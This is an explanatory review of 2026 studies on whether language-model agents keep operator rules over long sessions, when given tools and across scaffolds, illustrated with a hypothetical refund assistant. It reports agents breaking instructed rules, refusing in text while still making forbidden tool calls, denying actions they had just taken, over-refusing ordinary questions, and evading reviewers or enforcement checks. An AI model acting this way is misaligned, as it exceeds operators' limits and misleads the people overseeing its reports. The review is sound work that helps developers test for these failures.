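The rules in these conversations mostly came from users or files. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put the rules in the system prompt. They tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, giving each agent 12 programming tasks in one session. The tasks came in random order, so later ones were no harder on average. They ran each condition ten times.

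Every rule favoured one value over another, and the researchers tested each in both directions:

- **Efficiency or security:** rely on an earlier login check, or check the login again before every sensitive operation.
- **Convenience or security:** write test passwords into the code, or keep them out of it.
- **Utility or privacy:** export raw user records, or anonymise them.

In half the conditions, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. Some were written as friendly tips from a colleague, and others as warnings about fines and legal trouble. A program then checked whether the agent had followed the rule in each task.

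When GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency and the comments argued for security, it broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. A second model, which looked only for deliberate violations, found that their rate rose from 0% to 100%. When told to export raw records, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule without the comments but almost always broke it with them. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and both models increasingly left out the passwords under pressure.

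Agents followed the opposite rules much more consistently. Those told to protect security or privacy rarely stopped doing so, apart from Grok, which sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it after comments that the full data was needed. Grok and Haiku rarely broke the efficiency rule either, so the asymmetry varies between models.

In most of these violations, the model was more cautious than instructed. If the shop told Robin to refund anything under 20 dollars without proof of purchase, the comparable failure would be Robin gradually starting to ask for receipts. A test suite that covers only dangerous behaviour would miss this. Vague wording is an unlikely cause, since the instructions were 100 to 300 lines long and included an example for each of the 12 files.

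It is harder to say how much the length of the session contributed, because by the ninth task an agent has also read more comments arguing against the rule. Without the comments, violations were mostly rare. The exception, and the study's closest evidence of decay from length alone, was the instruction to include passwords, which GPT-5 mini and Grok broke more often as the session went on. The second model flagged no deliberate violations there, so the agents may have forgotten the passwords.

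In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) separates the effect of extra turns from that of user pressure more cleanly. Seven models wrote research proposals under five to eight fixed constraints, and another model scored their adherence from 0 to 4. The average score was 3.77 for a single reply, 3.66 after six turns in which the user mostly said "Continue", and 3.45 after six turns of requests such as making the idea more novel. A stricter judge scored some of the "Continue" runs, so the true effect of the extra turns may be smaller than the 0.11-point drop. At least over six turns, the type of request affected adherence more than the number of turns did.

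### Personas over a hundred rounds

The best controlled evidence on persona rules comes from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and put each character's description in the system message. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds and stayed well within the model's context window, so no text dropped out. They cut the dialogues at ten points and asked the same test questions at each.

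The user interviewed the character in one kind of dialogue and wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in the other. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency declined in both kinds, but more when the user wanted help. By the last round, the word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the same model without a persona had fallen by 41%.

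So the models drifted back towards their default behaviour, which made some of them safer. Early on, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. Robin would probably return slowly to a generic assistant's voice, especially since nearly all of its chats are about tasks. The change may be smaller, though, because "friendly and brief" is much closer to a model's default than a vampire is.

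In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied that default in 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might pick Python. Of 23 models tested on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 shifted by at least 0.30 on a three-point scale, compared with their answers after meaningless text of the same length.

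The shift was already present at the earliest point measured and shrank slightly with length across the 57 sessions, so it doesn't look like gradual dilution. Its size is also uncertain, because the average was above zero with some of the five judge models and below zero with others. The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which measured models' internal activity over up to 15 turns, found that models kept their default persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

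A fault in the scaffold can also look like decay. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, the agent began to speak of Paul as someone else. Repetition, which seemed the obvious cause, did not reproduce the failure in any of 46 attempts with the persona still in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

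The scaffold had sent the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In the logged requests, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation stayed intact. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and one heartbeat had as much effect as 15. Restoring the persona fixed the problem in all ten sessions that tested it. A developer should therefore check what the scaffold sent before concluding that the length of a session weakened a rule.

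### Do newer models hold rules better?

Recent models mostly seem to keep following rules as a session gets longer, at least over tens of turns. In Menon and colleagues' trading task, only the oldest model drifted on its own. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on rules that a user states once. The models gave a correct answer that also followed the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a 50-turn test with stricter kinds of rules, six of these models scored 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each of those scores is based on 72 answers, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is three more failures.

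The seventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 62.4% overall and was already at 64% at turn 3, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a high score. Recent models also varied widely in other tests. In Kruthof's experiment, pressure lowered GPT-5.4's score by just 0.01, but several other models that were current at the time lost far more. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, GPT-6 barely shifted, Claude Opus 5 shifted the most of the new models, by 1.20 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Size also helps, but even the largest models lost some of their persona in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues.

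None of these experiments tests how well a current model follows a company's policy rule in the system prompt over hundreds of turns, which a shop whose assistant has persistent memory would need to know. The evidence suggests that rules weaken less in good recent models, but a developer would still have to test its own model at the length its sessions will reach.

Asking a model whether it remembers a rule doesn't test whether it still follows the rule. In 88.6% of the failures that Zhu and Yuan recorded, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. The models in Kruthof's study restated their constraints with about 97% accuracy while their proposals departed from them.

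## Experiments that give the model tools

While Robin can only talk about refunds, it can at worst answer a request for 140 dollars with a promise that a human colleague has to correct. Once the shop adds a refund tool, Robin can pay out money by the same mistake. In 2026 several groups tested whether models also break rules more often when they have tools. Mostly they do, but the effect varies greatly in size between models, and some of it comes from how the researchers measured it.

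### What the model sees and what it can send back

The model receives a tool as more text. Anthropic's documentation lists the main parts as a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that sets out the arguments and their formats. Its example weather tool requires a location and accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as the unit. Robin's refund tool might require an order number and an amount. The model would learn that the amount is a number, but not that there is a 100-dollar limit unless someone wrote it into the description.

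Tools also change the model's reply, which can now contain a block of text and a separate block with a tool's name and arguments. In Anthropic's example, Claude says it will check the weather and requests the lookup in the same reply. The operator's code runs the call and normally ignores the text, so a model can refuse in the text and still make the call.

A model that doesn't call a tool hasn't necessarily refused, either. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, asked seven small open-weight models to use a given web page for a harmful task. When the models fetched the page, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

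### A transfer limit with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe the experiment closest to Robin's refund limit in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They simulated a bank whose written policy capped each transfer at 1,000 dollars and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the cap. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same policy and prompts with and without a transfer tool. The prompts were of five kinds, with 50 of each, and were worded as ordinary business requests.

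With the tool, the models attempted or completed forbidden transfers at these rates:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. In one example, one of the two models refused in chat to move $2,000 because of the limit. With the tool, it proposed two $1,000 transfers and made both.

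Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but in their results they report violation rates for Mistral of 18% for arithmetic and emergencies and 2% for claims of authority. So in emergencies Mistral did no worse with the tool than without it.

The comparison is also indirect, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer and the researchers could only judge its words. The experiment therefore can't measure how much more often a model breaks the limit when it has the tool, but it does show that a correct refusal in chat doesn't predict what Llama will do with a tool.

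Half of the runs with tools took place in an environment that blocked forbidden transfers, and the other half in one that allowed them. On the arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that blocking hid about half of the problem. But both figures are for 100 cases, which apparently combine 50 blocked runs and 50 unblocked ones. If Llama attempted violations equally often in both environments, half of its attempts would succeed simply because the researchers blocked transfers in only half of the runs. The practical advice still holds, because a shop that counts only completed refunds will miss every attempt its code stopped.

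### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six stronger models in simulated workplaces covering pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each workplace had four or five tools, such as a patient database or a store of passwords. The test produced 17,420 usable data points, 13,533 from requests for forbidden data and the rest from permitted requests.

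Most of the forbidden requests used known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, so the violation rates don't show what would happen with honest customers. The comparison between system prompts is more useful here, because the requests stayed the same. There were three wordings:

- **Neutral:** use the available tools to help the user.
- **Cautious:** also check that each action is authorised, don't open sensitive personal data without permission, and explain a refusal instead of making the call.
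- **Tool-encouraging:** also call the relevant tools before answering, because it is better to have too much data than too little.

Even with the cautious wording, models attempted the forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 cases. All six models did this. It was most common in GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging wording, where 211 of 266 text refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

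Some of these models may have changed course rather than contradicted themselves, because they made the calls before writing the final message. A model could open a record, see what was in it and then decline to share it. That is better than sharing it, but declining afterwards wouldn't help with a refund tool, because Robin would already have issued the refund. The next section covers agents that deny an action they have taken.

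In 219 cases, a model refused in its text but still attempted the forbidden call. Anyone who monitors only the chat will count these as successful refusals. Legal work accounted for 108 of them, although models attempted forbidden calls there less often than in most other fields. Legal requests often contain words like "privilege" and "confidentiality", which may prompt a refusal in the text without stopping the call.

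### What the wording changed

The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted a forbidden call. The last column repeats the comparison using only runs with at least one tool call of any kind.

| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Tool-encouraging | Range | Range in runs with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 21 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 57 points | 4 points |
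| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 33 points | 3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 29 points | 8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 39 points | 4 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 45 points | 4 points |

The neutral prompt contained no rule about sensitive data, so only the tool descriptions and the model's training could have prevented violations. The cautious prompt added a written rule. The difference between the two columns therefore roughly measures how much a rule in the prompt achieves once a model has tools. The rule reduced violations in every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points, but five of the six models still attempted the forbidden call in more than a quarter of runs.

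The prompt's wording mainly affected whether a model used tools at all. GPT-5.2 made no calls in 22% of runs with the neutral prompt, 67% with the cautious one and 2% with the tool-encouraging one. In runs where a model made at least one call, the wording made little difference. Claude's large lead also shrank in those runs, because it had made no calls in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. When it did make a call, it attempted something forbidden 76% of the time, compared with 85 to 89% for the others.

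DeepSeek's results went in the opposite direction from the other models'. When the prompt encouraged it to use tools, the share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and its violation rate fell. Cartagena and Teixeira can't explain this. A developer who had tested such a prompt only on DeepSeek would have thought it made the product safer.

The correction for avoiding tools probably goes too far. In four of the six workplaces, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right response. Leaving out the runs with no calls therefore removes many of a model's successes. Distinguishing good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools would require knowing how often each model completed the permitted requests. Cartagena and Teixeira used those requests to look for false alarms, which occurred in 3.8% of runs, but not to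 measure over-refusal.

### Calls that the software blocked

Each case also ran under three conditions: no monitoring, silent logging, and enforcement. Under enforcement, code blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from tool results. With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data into the model's text by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

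Models attempted forbidden calls about as often with enforcement as without it. No model's rate changed by more than 4.5 points, though the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect was 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches forbidden calls but has no detectable deterrent effect.

The design could hardly have detected a deterrent effect, because a model discovered the enforcement only when the code denied a call, and by then the run already counted as a violation. Telling the model about the checks beforehand would test deterrence better, as would counting how often it tries again after a denial.

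Telling the model about access controls might also backfire. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and listed the security practices it should follow. It then requested four production credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The code blocked the requests, but if a rewrite of the scaffold had dropped that check, the model's reasoning would have been the same and the credentials would have been released. The section on live systems discusses checks in code as a safeguard.

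### Seeing the tools or being told to use them

When a company turns a chatbot into an agent, it usually rewrites the system prompt to describe an autonomous agent, adds tool definitions and instructs the model to act, all at once. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 52% of the harmful requests that five open-weight models refused in chat led to an unsafe call when the models had tools. But the prompts for the tool version also named the tools to use, so the wording could account for some of the effect.

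Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test that pairs each request with the tools needed to carry it out, and gave them to eight open-weight models in five conditions:

- **Chat:** an ordinary assistant prompt with no tools.
- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt about an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but still no tools.
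- **Tools visible:** the relevant tools and seven general ones, such as sending email, with an instruction to answer in prose. The agent prompt no longer asks for tool calls.
- **Tools visible, calls encouraged:** the same, but with the full agent prompt.
- **Told to act:** the full agent prompt, the relevant tools and an instruction to carry out the request with them.

The table shows how often each model refused.

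| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
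| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

From chat to the last condition, refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points. A prompt describing the model as an agent made little difference by itself in most models, and its two largest effects, in Ministral and the larger Llama, were increases in refusal. Refusal fell in every model once the tools were visible, even though the models were told to answer in prose. Making the tools visible, without encouraging the models to call them, accounted for 23 to 62% of the total drop.

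In chat, seven of the eight models refused between 89% and almost 100% of requests, so a chat test would barely distinguish them. When told to act, the same seven refused between 10% and 79%.

Part of the drop in refusals may come from a change in scoring. Another language model judged refusals in the two conditions without tools, but in the other three a program checked whether the model had called the relevant tool. The scoring method changed at the same step where refusals began to fall. That change can't explain the further drop between seeing the tools and being told to act, since the program scored both conditions.

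Models without tools might also have declined because they couldn't do the task. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count a reply as a refusal if it gave only this reason. But they did count refusals that gave no reason. Most of the Llama models' refusals gave none, so the Llama figures are harder to interpret.

The main test stopped after one exchange. When Rodríguez and colleagues let models work through the tasks over several turns, most models' refusal rates were similar. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 32% of the full set of requests instead of 8%. The most dramatic figure in the table therefore probably overstates how rarely that model would refuse in a working agent.

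### A higher threshold for refusing

A model might refuse less often because tool definitions distract it from what the user wants. Rodríguez and colleagues checked this by recording the model's internal activity just before its first word. They calculated a direction in that activity from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and used each request's position along that direction as its harm score.

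The score still worked when the models had tools. It ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one 74 to 92% of the time, compared with 81 to 95% in chat. So the information that a request is harmful is still there, but it is slightly harder to read.

What differed was how high the score had to be before the model refused. If $h$ is the harm score, the refusal threshold $\theta$ is the score at which a refusal becomes as likely as not:

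$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h = \theta) = 0.5$$

In all eight models, the harm threshold for refusing a request was higher with tools than in chat. In chat, five models had a threshold below every harmful request in the test, so they would probably refuse even the mildest. With tools, the milder requests fell below the threshold, and the models often carried them out. For the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller for the most harmful third.

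If written rules work in a similar way, a model may be especially likely to break a refund limit, because paying a customer 140 dollars for a broken coffee machine is a very mild violation.

The threshold describes how the models behave, but nobody has found the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar internal signal, which was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma 3's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34% of the other models'. In most of these cases, the model made no call at all. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw the signal drop, but it dropped no more than activity along randomly chosen directions did, so the drop may have little to do with harm.

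Neither study explains where the higher threshold comes from, but training is an obvious possible cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training environments were chats without tool calls. When Anthropic added tool definitions to such environments, misbehaviour fell substantially in a test of agents facing ethical dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the training requests.

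That can't be the whole explanation, because training on chats alone also helped. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour on the same kind of test to about zero by training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems. Nawal and colleagues found that teaching models to refuse in plain text made some of them fetch fewer pages for harmful tasks, though those models still fetched some.

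### From trained-in refusals to an operator's rule

AgentHarm contains requests that models refuse because of their training rather than an operator's rule, so applying the main results to Robin's refund limit is an inference. Compaction affected trained-in norms and company rules very differently, and the two could differ here as well.

Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer. The system prompt, which stayed the same throughout, told the model not to disclose private information about third parties to unauthorised recipients. In each of 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to disclose such information to such a recipient, once in chat and once with a tool for sending the message and an instruction to use it.

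The refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.0% to 1.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 96.4% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. It fell by only 8 and 11 points for the two Gemma models. The drop of about 4 points for gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance, but that model had refused only 34% of the requests in chat.

A written rule in the system prompt can therefore lose nearly all of its effect on some models when the request comes with a tool and an instruction to act. This test can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction, because it had no condition in which the model could see the tool but wasn't told to act. Models also learn some respect for privacy in training, so this rule comes less purely from the operator than a spending limit would. Yu and colleagues tested a transfer cap, which comes only from the operator, but their experiment is weaker.

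These eight models are all fairly small, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest models in Cartagena and Teixeira's test, are older than their makers' current models. The current models may well do better, but a shop can't find out whether they do by testing them in chat.

### Tools that make a model refuse ordinary questions

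Adding a tool can also cause over-refusal. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but 63.5% when they had a related but unnecessary tool, such as a lookup for astronomical data.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Without tools, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's presence as a rule limiting which questions it could answer, though nobody had written such a rule. Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-20b were hardly affected.

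A short addition to the system prompt, stating that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer, brought the average back up to 88%. But it also reduced gpt-oss-20b's use of the tool from 94% to 72% of the cases that required it, although that model hadn't needed the help. A shop that gives Robin a refund tool should therefore check that Robin still answers questions about delivery times, as well as whether it stays within the limit.

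## Experiments that swap the whole scaffold

Moving Robin to another vendor's agent software would change everything around the model at once. In 2026 several research groups imitated such a move by running the same models in different scaffolds, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Gringras (2026) calculated in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that scaffold type explains only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. Huyut found that one model fell from first to last among four when the scaffold changed. A shop that relied on the 0.5% figure might not retest Robin after the move.

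### Safety questions in four set-ups

Gringras tested six models in their February 2026 versions, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from public tests of four things: social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and telling harmful requests apart from harmless ones that sound harmful. The models answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds:

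- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. Its tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** the same model, under a different prompt, criticises the answer for safety and accuracy, and the answering model may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call, the reducer, combines the results.

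When models answered the questions directly, 75.9% of their responses were safe. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had declared negligible in advance. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The map-reduce drop was still 5.6 points without the answers from Opus 4.6, which Gringras had used to build the test software.

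The ReAct result provides little evidence about working agents. The model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with data on tool use. In the rest, it just answered the question under a longer prompt.

The 0.5% figure also sounds smaller than it is. Every answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual answers. If $\bar{p}$ is the overall share of safe answers, the scaffolds explain roughly

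$$\frac{\text{variance of the four averages}}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})} \approx \frac{0.0009}{0.19} \approx 0.5\%$$

A 7-point drop in one of four set-ups is therefore enough to produce the published number. By the same formula, the rise from 2% to 15% in Robin's hypothetical example would explain only about 5% of the variation, even though the shop would pay out more than seven times as many forbidden refunds.

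Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the share of questions on which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras's tentative explanation is that when models split a question, they sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Final answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when this happened and 60% when it didn't. Opus did this on half of its questions and Llama on a quarter. Gringras ran this analysis after the results were known, and the questions that lead to copying may also lead to more agreement, so it doesn't establish that copying caused the sycophancy.

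Gringras had another model judge whether each answer to the harmful and harmless requests was a refusal. An earlier version of the study had used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, and the two methods agreed only modestly ($\kappa = 0.35$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Relying on the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured rate of information leaks in intermediate calls was 39.3% with the keyword program and 4.4% with the judge.

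This is a particular danger when comparing scaffolds, because a scaffold changes how answers look. A keyword program can misclassify a refusal as partial compliance if the model reasons at length before refusing.

### How delegation can lose a rule

Most of the decline under map-reduce occurred on multiple-choice questions, apparently because the workers rarely saw the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the call that splits the question, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers answered open questions, and the reducer, which did see the options, then had to pick one based on those answers.

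Adding the options to every worker's prompt recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, about two thirds for DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. This is consistent with a small comparison on 50 bias questions, in which DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a version built with the LangChain framework, where the workers also see the original question.

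Much of the 7.3-point drop therefore comes from the multiple-choice format, since a worker that doesn't see the answer options can score lower without being less safe. But a scaffold that can leave out the options when it delegates a task can leave out a rule in the same way.

Suppose Robin's new scaffold has a coordinator that divides each request among workers. The coordinator reads the returns policy and the complaint about the coffee machine, then sends the worker that holds the refund tool the task "refund 140 dollars, item arrived cracked." The worker never receives the refund limit. A reducer can still correct a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but here the worker has already issued the refund by the time the coordinator reads its report.

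Whether a rule reaches the workers depends on where the operator wrote it and how the scaffold builds each worker's prompt. In the map-reduce logs, words from the system prompt appeared in every worker's input, because the scaffold attached that prompt to each call. Gringras also piloted a scaffold called a Recursive Language Model, in which the model decides how many further calls to make. In that pilot, most calls received the answer options but none received the system prompt, reversing the losses seen with map-reduce.

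Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on simulated work in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.91 for keeping to limits on tools, and teams scored 0.64. For limits on files and records, the scores were 0.85 and 0.63. However, teams have more limits to break because each role has its own permissions. The researchers also hid the audit rules from the agents. The lower team scores therefore don't show that a written rule got lost between coordinator and worker.

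None of these studies measured how often that happens. A developer can find out for a particular product by logging what each worker receives and searching the logs for the rule. Gringras recommends checking every safety-critical instruction this way during audits.

### A bank's rules in five scaffolds

Huyut's experiment is closer to the shop's problem, because the rules come from an operator. The simulated bank has a forty-section manual, and one of its rules limits fee refunds to 50 euros per conversation, or 200 for a business. The tools never refuse an action, so nothing but the model, or a reviewer in one of the scaffolds, can stop a forbidden one. Four open-weight models of moderate size each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, which makes 3,120 conversations:

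- **Pipeline:** ordinary code looks everything up in advance, and the model returns a list of actions together with a message to the customer.
- **Tool loop:** the model calls one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its system prompt.
- **Policy by search:** a tool loop without the manual. The model can call a search tool, which returns the two sections that best match its keywords.
- **Long memory:** a tool loop with 80 harmless notes about the customer's history placed after the manual.
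- **Reviewer:** a tool loop in which the same model, in a separate call, reads the manual and the conversation and approves or blocks each action and message.

The table gives the share of cases with neither a violation nor an over-refusal.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
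| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

The averages vary by less than 5 points across scaffolds, but Qwen's results vary by 11.5. Qwen was the best model with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the policy. For DeepSeek V4.1, the scaffold made no detectable difference. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were at most 7.7 points apart, so for Qwen and the older DeepSeek, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice among these models.

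Comparing the best and worst of five results always exaggerates the difference a little, because some spread would appear by chance. But Qwen still did significantly worse with search than with either the pipeline or the reviewer after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The claim that scaffolds affect some models more than others is less certain. A direct test gave p = 0.07, meaning that if the scaffolds affected all four models equally, differences at least this uneven would appear in about 7% of such experiments. Huyut calls the evidence suggestive. The models also followed seven of the eleven groups of rules almost perfectly in every scaffold except the one with search, which left little difference to measure.

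**Policy by search.** Many companies keep their policies in a searchable collection because the text is too long for a prompt. The model broke rules somewhat more often with search than with the manual in the prompt (11.5% against 9.6%), though the difference could be due to chance. With search, it broke a rule in 17.1% of the 111 conversations where it never retrieved a relevant section, and in 10.3% of the other 513. Cases where keyword search fails may be harder in other ways too. But search also caused failures in areas where the tool loop with the manual in the prompt made no errors, such as offering new credit to customers in financial difficulty.

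**Long memory.** Adding the 80 notes raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. The effect was small but fairly consistent. In 13 cases only one of the two scaffolds led to a violation, and in 11 of those it was the one with the notes. The notes contained no arguments against any rule.

**The reviewer.** Adding a reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. The assistant refused permitted requests about as often with the reviewer (1.4%) as without it (1.6%), though Huyut had predicted an increase. The reviewer blocked something in 14% of conversations, and the scaffold used about 1.8 times as much input text as the plain tool loop. On fee refunds, the study's closest match to Robin's limit, 96% of cases were correct with the reviewer and 88% without it. The pipeline did nearly as well, at 95%, without a second model call.

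A reviewer that is the same model can make the same mistakes. The bank lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. They handled 67% of these cases correctly both in the tool loop and with the reviewer. A few lines of code can count days reliably, so a reviewer is the wrong remedy for a rule of this kind.

Reviewers can also cause over-refusal. In Gringras's test, accuracy on bias questions with a clear answer in the accompanying passage fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with the critic in the multi-agent scaffold. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied only how insistently the prompts asked the model to look for bias. The mildest wording changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model. With the most insistent wording, models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that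 had a clear answer, up from 9.4% when they answered directly.

The reviewer's instructions seem to explain the difference. Huyut's reviewer compared each action with a written manual, while the critic was told in general terms to look for unsafe or biased content. If the shop adds a reviewer to Robin, it should probably give the reviewer the returns policy and ask whether the refund complies, not whether the reply seems risky.

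### Violations that the transcript hides

In Huyut's simulated bank, 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation included a message denying the action that the agent had just carried out. In a typical case, a customer asks to withdraw from a credit agreement after the 14-day withdrawal period has ended, and the agent processes the withdrawal. The customer then asks for an exception, and the agent replies that the period has expired and it can't process the request.

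Two of the four tested models also judged the conversations, including their own. They compared each conversation with the tool trace, and Huyut counted a denial only when both found one. A person who checked 100 conversations without seeing the models' labels mostly agreed with them. The customer's second message was scripted, though, and in these cases it assumed the agent had refused. That could have prompted some of the denials, so Huyut treats the 26% as approximate.

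The scaffold affected how well violations were hidden. In the pipeline, which had the second-best record overall, 41% of violations came with a denial. The pipeline has the model write its list of actions before its message. In several conversations, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. Putting the message first might have caught some of these errors, but Huyut didn't test that.

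A simple automatic check found the opposite error, claiming to have done something that never happened, in only 0.1% of conversations. A shop that searched Robin's chats for false promises would therefore find almost none, and some of the forbidden refunds would look like firm refusals.

### Tasks without a written rule

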